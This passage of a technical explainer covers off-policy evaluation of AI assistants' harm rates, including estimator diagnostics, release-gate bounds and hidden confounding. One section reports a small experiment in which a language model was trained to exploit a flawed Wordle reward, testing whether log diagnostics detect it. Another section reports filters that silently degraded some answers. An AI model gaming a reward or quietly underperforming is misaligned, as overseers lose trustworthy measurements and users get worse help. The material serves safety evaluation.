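OTROPE, which Xiang and colleagues published in September 2026, is for cases where no such labels exist and the models' probabilities are unavailable. It compares responses by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Score the old and new responses with the grader.
2. Convert each request and its response into an embedding.
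3. Calculate the distance from every old response to every new one.
4. Choose weights for the old responses that make their distribution as close as possible to that of the new ones.
5. Add the weighted average of the grader's errors to its average score for the new responses.

Step 4 uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost. Let Γᵢⱼ be the amount moved between old response i and new response j, and cᵢⱼ the distance between them. The method minimises

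Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ, with Σᵢ Γᵢⱼ = 1/N for every j, and ωᵢ = Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ

The weights have no other constraints, so the optimal plan matches each new response to the nearest old one. In effect, OTROPE corrects the grader's score for each new response by the grader's error on the most similar human-labelled response. In practice, Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that spreads each match over several neighbours.

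The estimate provably converges to the truth under two assumptions. Every region of the embedding space where the new model's responses fall must also contain responses from the old model, and the grader's error must change smoothly with the embedding. The estimate also converges if the grader becomes accurate for every response, regardless of the weights.

They also assume that old responses are not too sparse near any new one, which lets them bound how fast the error shrinks. One term in the bound shrinks as n^(−1/d₀), where n is the number of labels and d₀ is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. They estimate d₀ at 24 to 29 in their data, so halving this term would take at least 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many labels. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual error may be smaller, but the bound gives little assurance about a log of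 realistic size.

In a simulation with 1,000 labels and a moderate difference between the policies, OTROPE had an average error of 0.20, compared with 1.14 for the doubly robust estimator and 2.06 for prediction-powered inference. But Xiang and colleagues supplied an embedding that already contained the one feature of the response that affected the outcome.

They also estimated how often people would prefer a model's responses to those of a group of opponents. The grader combined five small language models. The table gives average errors in percentage points and includes the judgement of DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, for comparison.

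| Target | True win rate | Prediction-powered inference | Doubly robust | OTROPE | DeepSeek-V3.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.5% | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.7% | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 22.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 13.9 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 87.0% | 10.5 | 12.9 | 7.1 | 16.4 |

OTROPE was the most accurate in every row, but the comparison has limits. The true probabilities were unavailable, so the doubly robust estimator used weights from a classifier trained to tell the two models' responses apart. For the two GPT models, each of the ten repetitions drew 1,600 labelled comparisons from the same 1,615, so they give little evidence of how the results would vary with new data. OTROPE also depended on the embedding. When Xiang and colleagues compressed the embedding to 64 numbers instead of 128, its error for GPT-3.5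 Turbo rose from 1.0 to 7.6 points, almost as high as for prediction-powered inference.

An error of five percentage points may be acceptable for a win rate of 75%, but it is several times the 1.08% harm rate in the running example. Errors might be smaller for a rare outcome, but Xiang and colleagues did not test one, and none of their labels concerned safety.

### What an embedding can miss

General-purpose embeddings mainly capture the topic and overall meaning of a text, but whether an answer is dangerous can depend on a single number or step. Two sets of instructions that differ only in one temperature will have almost the same embedding, even if only one of them works. If the grader tends to miss the ones that work, its error changes sharply between neighbouring texts, and the smoothness assumption fails. In the running example, if the embedding didn't distinguish brief answers from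 detailed ones, OTROPE would weight them about equally and give 7.1% again, instead of 8.75%. A developer can check for this by comparing the embeddings of answers that differ only in a dangerous detail. If they are closer together than ordinary neighbours, the embedding is unsuitable.

OTROPE also matches every new response to old ones, however far away the nearest old one is. Suppose the new assistant sometimes gives dangerous instructions in a code that the old one never used, and the grader scores them as harmless nonsense. The nearest labelled responses may be real nonsense, which the grader scored correctly, so the correction would be zero. Because the weights always add up to 1, their sum would not reveal the poor match.

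The distances can reveal some of these cases. Xiang and colleagues compared each new response's distance to the nearest old response with its distance to the nearest other new one. The two distances were about equal for the two GPT models. In the tests involving Claude, the nearest old responses were nearly six times as far away as the nearest new ones, and OTROPE's errors were larger in those tests. Reviewers should therefore label the new responses that are furthest from any labelled one, and the developer should report how many there are.

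## Checking whether an estimate can be trusted

An estimator produces a number from any log, even one with almost no information about the new policy. Many faults show up in the weights, so an analyst should examine them before looking at the estimate.

### Six checks, in order

| Check | Running example | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | 1.00, with a 95% interval of 0.994 to 1.006 | The interval excludes 1 |
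| Effective sample size | 54,300 of 100,000 records, and 229 of 276 harms | There are too few effective harms for the precision the decision needs |
| Largest weights | The top 1% of records hold 5% of the total weight | Removing one record would change the decision |
| Calibration of estimated propensities | Unnecessary, because the log has the true ones | Predicted and actual frequencies clearly differ in any period or group |
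| Overlap within subgroups | 4,000 answers to risky requests | An important group has few or no answers |
| Trial on a policy of known value | Predicted harm rate of 0.176% for an older assistant | The prediction and the known value differ by more than chance allows |

**Mean weight.** The weights should average 1 for any target policy, and London and Joachims (2022) use this as a test in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*. The target policy can be an artificial one, such as always choosing the same action. In the example of the overlooked output filter, the analyst uses a propensity of 50% for answering risky requests when the true value is 20%. The mean weight is then 0.88 for a policy that always answers and 1.12 for one that always declines, both much further from 1 than chance would explain. For a policy that chooses between answering and declining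 by coin toss, the two errors cancel and the mean weight is 1.00. It is therefore worth testing each action separately, although this produces more false alarms when there are many actions.

A mean weight below 1 can also reveal missing overlap. If the old assistant had declined every risky request, the mean weight for a new policy that answers everything would be 0.80. The missing 0.20 is the share of the new policy's decisions that the log has no evidence about, so its harm rate could be anywhere from 0.08% to 20.08%. In simulations with ten actions and 100,000 records, London and Joachims' tests almost always detected missing overlap when the rarest action was unavailable in at least 10% of records. They warn against testing a target policy trained on the same log, because that training can move the mean away from 1 when there is no problem, or hide a real problem by moving the mean towards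 1.

The mean importance weight doesn't depend on the outcomes, so checking that it is close to 1 won't reveal that half the harm reports are lost. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that this test and similar ones also fail to detect hidden confounders.

**Effective sample size.** The figure of 54,300 depends only on the weights, so it is a poor guide to how precisely a rare outcome is estimated. A more useful figure is the effective number of harms, (Σwy)² / Σw²y, which is 229 in the running example. The 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is roughly 2 divided by the square root of this number, or 13%. With only 20 effective harms, it would be about 44%. Clipping inflates both figures, so the analyst should calculate them from the original weights.

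In the running example, a single harmful record with a propensity of 0.001 would add one percentage point to the estimate, nearly doubling it. Someone should read the records with the largest weights individually to find out whether each action really was that unlikely or the logged propensity is wrong.

**Calibration.** If the analyst estimated the propensities, the old assistant should have answered about 20% of the requests with an estimated propensity of 20%. Small propensities need the most care, since estimating 10% when the true value is 5% halves the weight. Calibration also has to be checked within separate periods and groups. In the earlier example of an assistant that became stricter halfway through, an estimated propensity of 20% for risky requests matches the overall frequency and gives a mean weight of 1, but the mean weight is 1.75 in the first period and 0.25 in the second.

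**Overlap within subgroups.** Suppose 200 of the risky requests concern a topic on which the old assistant always declined. The overall mean weight would be about 0.998, too close to 1 to reveal a problem. If answering those requests caused harm half the time, the estimate would leave out 100 harms. Checking the mean weight for that topic alone would reveal the problem, because it would be zero.

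If two policies have run on the same population, an analyst can use one policy's log to predict the other's value and compare the prediction with the observed result. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) provides data for such comparisons from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer. For seven days, its website randomly assigned each recommendation either to a policy that chose items at random or to an algorithm that favoured items likely to get clicks. In the largest campaign, users clicked on 0.35% of the random recommendations and 0.50% of the algorithm's. A good estimator should recover the algorithm's 0.50% from the random policy's log.

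A developer can do the same with an older version of an assistant. If that version answered 10% of risky requests and 95% of ordinary ones, the estimate of its harm rate from the current log is 0.176%, give or take 0.022 percentage points. If the older version's own log is of similar size and shows a rate of 0.25%, something is wrong, perhaps because the two versions gave different amounts of detail. If the older version behaved much like the current one, passing this check is only weak evidence that the estimate for a very different new version will be accurate.

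### Can a failed check reveal a bad policy?

A low effective sample size means that the new policy acts differently from the old one. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small 2026 experiment, tested whether a low value can also reveal reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a flawed reward while doing worse at the real task.

A language model with 0.5 billion parameters played Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word within six turns, using a list of 156 words. The logging policy, a version of the model trained to solve the puzzle, played 2,000 games with 15% random exploration to provide overlap. The flawed reward gave too much credit for correct letters in the wrong position. Seven attempts to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning failed, so the experimenter trained the model to imitate a scripted player that exploited the reward.

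The table compares each policy's true average on the flawed reward with the self-normalised estimate from the log. The experimenter decided in advance to distrust any estimate with an effective sample size below 5% of the games.

| Policy | True reward | Estimate | Effective sample size | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 0.385 to 0.401 | 0.397 | 64% | 7 |
| Worse at the game, no hacking | 0.355 | 0.365 | 12% | 42 |
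| Much better at the game | 0.492 | 0.492 | 3% | 169 |
| Mild hacker | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0% | 2,041 |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0% | 64 |
| Severe hacker | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0% | 223 |

All three hackers had effective sample sizes that rounded to zero. The policy that had become much better at the game also failed the 5% test, while the one that had simply become worse passed. The experimenter then adjusted a harmless policy until its weights varied about as much as those of the hacker that solved more games. None of the six diagnostics met the preset standard for responding more to hacking than to distance from the old policy.

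The share of words that the old policy would almost never have chosen looked more promising. It was at most 5% for the harmless policies, 12% for the worse one and 15% to 16% for the hackers. However, the experimenter had not tried to build a hacker that used ordinary words or a harmless policy that used unusual ones. The off-policy results also come from one random seed, one tiny model and one flawed reward, so the pattern may not appear elsewhere.

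Even perfect estimates would have made the reward hackers look like improvements, because the log recorded the flawed reward. A safety team has the same problem if a new assistant learns to cause harms that the grader misses. When the effective sample size is very low, it is sensible to test the policy directly in a sandbox rather than assume it is dangerous or safe.

### How wide should the interval be?

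An estimate that passes the checks still has random error. The table gives three 95% intervals for the running example's estimate of 1.08%. All three assume correct weights and independent records.

| Method | Margin either side, in percentage points | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.14 | Enough harms, and no dominant record |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | 0.26 | A known maximum weight |
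| Hoeffding's inequality | 2.1 | A known maximum weight |

The normal approximation multiplies the standard error by 1.96. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent records is roughly normally distributed. The approximation is reasonable with 276 harms and a maximum weight of 5, but not with a handful of harms. If the log had no harms at all, the standard error would be zero and the interval would wrongly imply certainty.

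The other two methods are valid for a log of any size. With b for the largest possible weighted outcome, here 5, Hoeffding's margin is

b √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05. It allows for the greatest variance possible within that range, which is why it is so wide. Matching the normal margin would take about 24 million requests. The empirical Bernstein bound uses V, the variance of the weighted outcomes in the log:

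√(2V ln(4/δ) / n) + 7b ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1))

For a rare harm, V is much smaller than the maximum, so this bound is far tighter. If the log had no harms, the bound would still allow a harm rate of up to about 0.05%.

Requests are often not independent because one person sends many of them. The analyst should then sum each user's weighted outcomes and treat users, not requests, as the independent units.

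### Bounds as a gate before deployment

Thomas and colleagues introduced high-confidence off-policy evaluation in 2015. It calculates a lower bound on a new policy's average reward, so a developer can release the policy only if the bound exceeds a chosen limit, such as the old policy's performance. When the estimate measures harm instead, the upper bound must be below the limit. Suppose the limit is 1.25% in the running example. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.20% by the normal approximation, 1.32% by empirical Bernstein and 3.0% by Hoeffding. The policy passes only by the normal approximation, so the developer must choose the method in advance.

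Gates are harder to build for runs with many steps because the largest possible weight can be enormous. In Thomas and colleagues' simulation of a car climbing a hill, the largest possible weighted reward was about 2.5 billion, though the largest among 100,000 runs was only 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's lower bound on the average was about −5.8 million, and the empirical Bernstein bound was about −130,000. They therefore capped each weighted reward at c before applying the Bernstein bound. Capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They used a twentieth of the runs to choose c and the rest to calculate the bound, which was 0.154.

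The method was also tested in a simulator of advertising on a large company's website. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per run and the new one 0.086. With 2 million runs from the old policy, the lower bound on the new policy's average was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million runs, it was 0.0803.

This reasoning is safe for rewards but not for harms coded as 1, which capping and missing overlap can both understate. A developer can avoid both problems by coding safe outcomes as 1, finding a lower bound on the safety rate, and subtracting it from 100%. Any missing evidence then counts against the new policy. If the old assistant had declined every risky request, an empirical Bernstein upper bound with harm coded as 1 would be 0.11%, far below the true rate of 1.08%. With safe outcomes coded as 1, it would be 20.5%. This coding is less precise, and in the original running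 example it raises the bound from 1.32% to 1.90%. For a release decision, the added safety is worth the lost precision unless the analyst has established overlap in every important subgroup.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds the gate into a complete procedure that searches for a policy, tests it, and returns either that policy or "no solution found". The paper compares the capped bound with two approximate ones: Student's t-test, which resembles the normal approximation, and the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws records from the log with replacement and measures how much the average varies. In a simulated car task, each approved a bad policy in fewer than 0.6% of trials, well below the permitted 5%. The capped bound needed the most data, which *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes as prohibitive in fields such as robotics, where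 data are scarce.

The t-test is less safe for bounding harm than its good record on reward suggests. When rare outcomes carry large weights, the estimates from most logs fall below the true average. A lower bound on reward is then cautious, but an upper bound on harm will be too low more often than the stated 5%.

### Choosing among many candidates

When a developer evaluates many candidates and picks the one with the lowest estimated harm, the winner's estimate is usually too low, because the choice favours candidates whose random errors lowered their estimates. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true harm rate of 1.08% and independent errors of the usual size. The lowest estimate will average 0.95%, or 0.85% with 1,000 candidates. Estimates from the same log share records, so their errors are correlated, which usually makes the underestimate smaller but doesn't reverse it. A search also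 tends to find policies whose harms fall where the log has no overlap, because the estimate counts those harms as zero.

This problem arose in the Wordle experiment, where one policy at first qualified as a hacker because its score on the real task had fallen by 0.051. When the experimenter repeated the training and used a more precise test, the changes were −0.002 and +0.002.

Testing several policies also makes it more likely that a bad one will be approved. If each test has a 5% chance of approving a bad policy, testing two policies can raise the overall chance to 10%. For k tests that each have a chance δ of this error, the overall chance can be as high as kδ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) replaces the original paper's figure of 2δ with kδ.

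Thomas and colleagues address this by searching for a candidate on one fifth of the data and testing only that candidate on the rest. In the running example, holding back a fifth of the log for the search raises the normal upper bound only from 1.20% to 1.21%. Alternatively, the developer can test all 20 candidates on the whole log with a permitted error of 0.25% each, which raises the bound to 1.28%. If the chosen candidate fails, trying another on the same test data counts as a second test.

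Estimating the difference between a candidate and the current policy directly, as *Δ-OPE* (2024) proposes, makes it easier to tell whether the candidate is better. Suppose a new assistant would answer 25% of risky requests instead of 20%, with no other change. The estimated increase in the harm rate is 0.05 points. An analyst who treated the two policies' estimates as independent would get a margin of error of 0.05 points and could barely distinguish the increase from zero. Averaging (w − 1)y over the log gives the same difference with a margin of 0.007 points, because the random errors shared by the two estimates cancel.

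### Which estimators do best?

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments and found no overall winner. The most successful method, a version of MAGIC, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of conditions. MAGIC uses doubly robust estimates for the early part of a run and a model for the rest. Fitted Q evaluation on its own came second, at 23.7%.

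| Condition | Finding |
|---|---|
| Little data | Fitted Q evaluation was the best of the methods based mainly on a model |
| Long runs | Ratios of state visits beat products of weights |
| Context missing important information | Doubly robust methods clearly beat models alone |
| Estimated propensities and little data | Models alone often beat doubly robust methods |
| Random environment and little data | Models alone often beat their doubly robust versions |
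| Weights only | Self-normalised per-decision weighting was usually best |

The difference between the policies could affect accuracy more than the length of the runs. Starting from short runs and similar policies, lengthening the runs made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate. In a driving game with runs of 1,000 steps, no model-based method convincingly beat the plain average of the log. Voloshin and colleagues also point out that an analyst normally has no true value to use when tuning an estimator's settings, which is another reason to run a trial on a known policy.

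A developer choosing between candidates may care more about their order than their exact values, so *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) covers both evaluation and selection. One of its measures is regret@k, which *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains as the gap between the best candidate overall and the best of the k candidates that the estimator ranks highest. An estimator that made every harm rate 0.5 points too low would have zero regret@k because it would rank the candidates correctly, but a gate with a fixed limit could then pass a candidate whose true harm rate is too high.

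Later work extends this approach. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) compares a new simulator-based method with six others on ten policies per task, using error, rank correlation and regret@1. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) uses more varied candidate policies with added randomness, and examines both the risk and the return of the policies an estimator selects. This suits a safety team better, because an estimator that usually picks a good assistant may occasionally pick a disastrous one.

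## When the old policy acted on information the log lacks

All the estimators described so far assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the old policy's choices and the outcomes. A hidden confounder breaks this assumption, and most checks on an estimate can't detect it.

### A hidden reputation score

Suppose the assistant in the running example could see a reputation score for each account, but nobody logged it. Half of the 20,000 risky requests come from accounts with a bad score. Answering a risky request still causes harm 5% of the time on average, so the true harm rate of answering everything remains 1.08%.

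| Score | Risky requests | Answered | Harm rate of answering | Harms in the log | Harms if all answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 9% | 18 | 900 |
| Good | 10,000 | 3,800 (38%) | 1% | 38 | 100 |
| All | 20,000 | 4,000 (20%) | 5% | 56 | 1,000 |

An analyst without the score sees only 4,000 answers and 56 harms. The recorded average propensity is 20%, so each harm gets a weight of 5 and the 56 count as 280. Adding 80 for ordinary requests gives an estimate of 0.36%, a third of the true rate. The usual 95% interval, 0.28% to 0.44%, is also far below the true rate.

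The weights are the same as before, with a mean of 1.00 and an effective sample size of 54,300. Switching estimators doesn't help either. The direct method, which applies the log's 1.4% harm rate to all risky requests, also gives 0.36%, and so does the doubly robust estimator.

A trial on a policy of known value can sometimes reveal the problem. Suppose an older assistant ignored the score and answered 10% of risky requests. Its true harm rate would be 0.176%, but the estimate from the current log would be 0.104%. If the older assistant had instead answered 1% of requests from bad accounts and 19% from good ones, its true rate would also be 0.104%, so the trial would not reveal the problem.

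Recorded propensities would correct the estimate here too. Dividing by the probability the assistant actually used for each request, 2% or 38%, gives a weighted total of 18 / 0.02 + 38 / 0.38 = 1,000, even if the log doesn't contain the score.

### Where this happens in AI products

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) points out that even automated systems in technology companies depend on features that nobody logs. AI products depend on several such features.

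Some filters depend on the account. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies. Two users can then send the same message and be treated differently for a reason that isn't in the conversation. Other filters are hidden from users. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Claude Fable 5 at first silently gave worse answers to some requests for help with training frontier language models. After complaints, Anthropic began openly sending these requests to a less capable model. An outside researcher using conversations from before the change could not have known which answers the filter affected.

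Routing between models causes the same problem. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes monitors that sent suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. Some checks applied to whole accounts, and users could regain access by verifying their identity. The request logs showed which model responded, but an analyst would also need the account's status. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI described three access levels, with different safeguards and verification requirements.

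Users also choose which model to use. Anthropic (2026) found that users picked Opus, then its most capable model class, for tasks that normally earn higher wages. The Decoder reports that paying users chose Opus for 55% of coding tasks and 45% of educational ones. An analyst can adjust for the type of task, but not for a user's skill or purpose if the log omits them.

Human overrides can also depend on information the log lacks. OpenAI advises developers of agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to deny unauthorised actions and pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval. If a reviewer rejects an action because of a phone call with the customer, the log may contain the rejection but not the reason.

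### How far off could the estimate be?

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden confounder with a limit on how strong one could be. Let p be the recorded propensity and p* the propensity given the hidden information. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits the ratio of their odds to a factor of Γ:

1/Γ ≤ [p* / (1 − p*)] / [p / (1 − p)] ≤ Γ

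Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. For an answered risky request, p is 20%, so the odds are 0.25. With Γ = 2, the true odds lie between 0.125 and 0.5, so p* lies between 11% and 33%.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, turn this into limits on the weights. With W = 1/p for the recorded inverse propensity and W* = 1/p* for the true one,

1 + (W − 1)/Γ ≤ W* ≤ 1 + Γ(W − 1)

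The formula follows because W − 1 is the reciprocal of the odds. For a target policy that always answers, W is also the importance weight. The range of estimates comes from giving all 56 harms the smallest or largest allowed weight. The table assumes the propensities for ordinary requests are right.

| Γ | Weight of each risky harm | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.36% |
| 2 | 3 to 9 | 0.25% to 0.58% |
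| 4.2 | 2.0 to 17.8 | 0.19% to 1.08% |
| 12.25 | 1.3 to 50 | 0.15% to 2.88% |

With a factor of 2, the range still doesn't include the true value. The upper end reaches it only at a factor of about 4.2. The reputation score changes the odds by a factor of up to 12.25, since the odds at 2% are about 0.02 instead of 0.25. A smaller factor is enough for the range to include the true value because the upper end is calculated as if all 56 harms came from the accounts answered least often, when only 18 did. These ranges don't include random error, which would add about 0.13 points to the upper end at Γ = 2.

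Self-normalised weights can make the range needlessly wide. An earlier method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya uses them and would give 0.21% to 0.63% at Γ = 2. At the upper end, harmful risky answers get a weight of 9 and harmless ones a weight of 3, so together they represent only about 12,300 risky requests, although the log contains 20,000. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) excludes weights that conflict with the recorded data like this, and proves that one additional constraint, based on a quantile of the outcome, gives the narrowest valid range. For a yes-or-no harm, the constraint doesn't affect the upper end unless the harm rate among logged answers exceeds 1/(Γ + 1), which is a third when Γ = 2. The ranges in the table are therefore as narrow as possible.

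The data can't determine Γ, so the analyst has to justify a value. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn, measuring how much the odds change, and then asking whether a hidden variable could change them as much. In the running example, the assistant answers 80% of all requests, which gives odds of 4, but its odds of answering a risky request are 0.25. Leaving out the request type therefore changes the odds for risky requests by a factor of 16. A hidden variable that changed the odds as much would raise the upper end to 3.7%.

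It is often easier to start from the decision and ask how much hidden confounding would reverse it. If the highest acceptable harm rate were 0.5%, the estimate of 0.36% would pass, but hidden confounding by a factor of only 1.6 would raise the upper end of the range to that limit. A developer who knows that the assistant used account information should not rely on such a result.

### Hidden causes in long runs

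Hidden confounding is much more damaging when it affects every step of a conversation or agent run. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which the actions have no effect on the outcome. In an agent version of this example, half of all tasks end in harm whatever the agent does. At each step the agent either carries on or checks with its user, and a hidden signal makes the odds of carrying on twice as high in tasks that end in harm as in those that don't.

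The true harm rate of always carrying on is 50% with either one step or ten, but the estimate is 59% with one step and 97% with ten. The ten-step estimate is so high because a ten-step run in which the agent always carried on is 32 times as likely to come from a harmful task as from a harmless one.

Namkoong and colleagues measure confounding by comparing the odds of an action under two values of the hidden variable. Kallus and Zhou compare the odds under each value with the recorded average. The reputation score's confounding factor is 30 by the first measure and 12.25 by the second, so an analyst should not reuse a plausible value from one method in the other.

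Useful bounds are possible when hidden information affects only one known decision. For example, an AI product might use unlogged account information to route a conversation at the start, then make every later decision from logged text. Namkoong and colleagues calculate a lower bound on reward by fitting a model with a loss that penalises overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates. For an upper bound on harm, the heavier penalty would apply to underestimates.

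In a test on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, unrecorded conditions influenced only the first decision about antibiotics. The true value of the factor Γ was 5. The method's bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better until the assumed Γ reached 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplied or divided each run's weight by Γ, could no longer distinguish the policies when Γ was 1.75. Poor overlap became a problem after about ten steps.

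*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the odds limit to processes that continue indefinitely.

### Learning a policy that allows for hidden causes

A learning method that ignores hidden confounding will favour actions that look safe in the log but are not. Suppose answering a risky request adds 1 unit of value and each harm subtracts 50. At the log's harm rate of 1.4%, answering has an average net value of 0.3 units, so the method would learn to answer every risky request. At the true rate of 5%, the average net value is −1.5 units.

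Kallus and Zhou instead compare each candidate with a baseline, such as the current policy, under the least favourable weights that Γ allows. Their algorithm finds those weights, adjusts the candidate to do better under them, and repeats. In the example, the baseline could be to decline every risky request. With Γ = 2, the harm rate could be as high as 504 / 20,000, or 2.5%. Answering would then lose about 0.26 units, so the method would keep the baseline.

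If Γ is large enough, the learned policy is guaranteed to do no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the log grows. The method can always choose the baseline, which has zero loss relative to itself, so it chooses another policy only if that policy looks better under every allowed set of weights.

Kallus and Zhou tested this on hormone therapy after menopause. Observational studies had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but a randomised trial was stopped early after finding a dangerous increase. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 observational records and evaluated them on 13,594 trial records. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial benefit of treatment, which they varied. When the benefit was moderate, standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better at moderate values of Γ. When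 treatment was good for almost everyone, the robust method did worse than the standard one because it treated too few people. An assistant trained this way could refuse too many harmless requests if Γ were too high.

Later work improves the statistical methods. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that Kallus and Zhou's method has no explicit formula for the bounds and doesn't estimate them as precisely as the data allow. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives explicit formulas for the worst case and combines them with doubly robust estimation.

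### Instruments and proxies

An instrument is something that changes the action, is unrelated to the hidden cause, and affects the outcome only through the action. A random change in a filter's strictness could be one. Suppose the assistant applies a looser filter to a random half of the risky requests, and this raises its answer rate from 2% to 4% for bad accounts and from 38% to 40% for good ones. That half would have 200 more answers and 10 more harms than the other half, which gives the correct rate of 5% harms per answer.

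This works only because the looser filter raised both answer rates by the same amount. If it had affected only good accounts, the result would be 1%. In general, an instrument identifies the effect for the requests whose treatment it changes, and applying the result to all requests requires another assumption. The estimate is also imprecise, because the difference of 10 harms (38 minus 28) has a standard error of about 8. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) develops the use of instruments for off-policy evaluation.

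Proxies are recorded variables, such as an account's age or past complaints, that imperfectly reflect the hidden cause. Adjusting for a proxy as if it were the hidden cause may remove little of the bias. If a logged flag matched the reputation score for 80% of both good and bad accounts, adjusting for it would raise the estimate only from 0.36% to 0.43%.

Methods designed for proxies can do better by using two. One may be related to the action but must not affect the outcome directly, and the other may be related to the outcome but must not be affected by the action. Both must also vary enough with the hidden cause to distinguish its values. Account age might fail the first requirement if experienced users are better at carrying out dangerous instructions. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) addresses many-step processes in which part of the situation is hidden.

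### Using a small experiment to test the log

A small randomised experiment can show whether hidden confounding is present. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) uses a randomised trial to test whether confounding exceeds a given strength, and uses that test to calculate a lower bound on the strength.

In the running example, suppose the assistant answers 200 randomly chosen risky requests regardless of the score. About 10 answers would lead to harm, compared with about 3 at the log's rate of 1.4%. If the log's rate were right, the chance of 10 or more answers leading to harm would be less than one in a thousand. To explain a harm rate of 5%, Γ must be at least 4.2, or about 2.2 after allowing for chance in the experiment. The analyst can use this as the minimum Γ in the sensitivity analysis, but the experiment itself causes harm and is unsuitable for the most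 dangerous requests.

### Comparing models that users chose themselves

When users choose their own model, two identical models can appear to differ in safety. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users have harmful purposes, and the model causes harm for 9% of them and 1% of everyone else, whichever model they choose. If 80% of the users with harmful purposes choose model B and everyone else splits evenly between the two, the harm rate in the log is 1.3% for model A and 2.2% for model B.

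In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis combine such a log with a small experiment that assigns models at random, and with new outputs generated by running each model on stored contexts. Their causal graph has five variables: the context X, the user's hidden state U, the chosen model A, its output M and the outcome Y. The hidden state influences both the choice of model and the outcome. The method requires that the hidden state not influence the output once the context and model are fixed, and that the model affect the outcome only through its output. The second condition would fail if users rated the same text more highly because they knew which model wrote it.

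Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment for context x and output m. The theorem gives the value of model a in context x as

q(x, a) = E[r(x, M)], with M drawn by running model a on x

With random assignment, the model a user gets doesn't depend on anything about the user. The hidden state doesn't affect the output either, so users who receive a particular output are representative of all users with that context. The experiment therefore gives an unbiased score for each output, and running the model shows how often it produces each one.

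The theorem also requires that outputs have the same effect in the experiment as in ordinary use, that the regenerated outputs match what the model would produce in use, and that the experiment covers those outputs. Estimating a model's overall value also requires the experiment's contexts to represent the population of interest. The result covers only models included in the experiment, and a simple average of each model's experimental outcomes would already estimate its overall value. Regenerating outputs also makes it possible to predict how a model will do in a particular context and to share labels between models that write similar texts.

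The theorem doesn't require the log, but the log can make the estimate of r more precise. The table shows six ways of estimating r and their results on a summarisation test. Regret is the gap in quality between the best model for each article and the one the method recommends. The last column shows the percentage by which each method's regret exceeds that of the best method in each setting, averaged across settings.

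| Method | How it estimates the score | Average rank of 6 | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Fits the log and experiment together, with their balance chosen by tests on held-out experimental data | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Fits the log alone | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Fits the experiment alone | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Fits the log, then uses the experiment to correct it | 3.21 | 7.9% |
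| CVCI-Residual | Fits the log, then fits the remaining errors using both sources | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | Learns features from the log, then fits the experiment using only those features | 5.62 | 77.6% |

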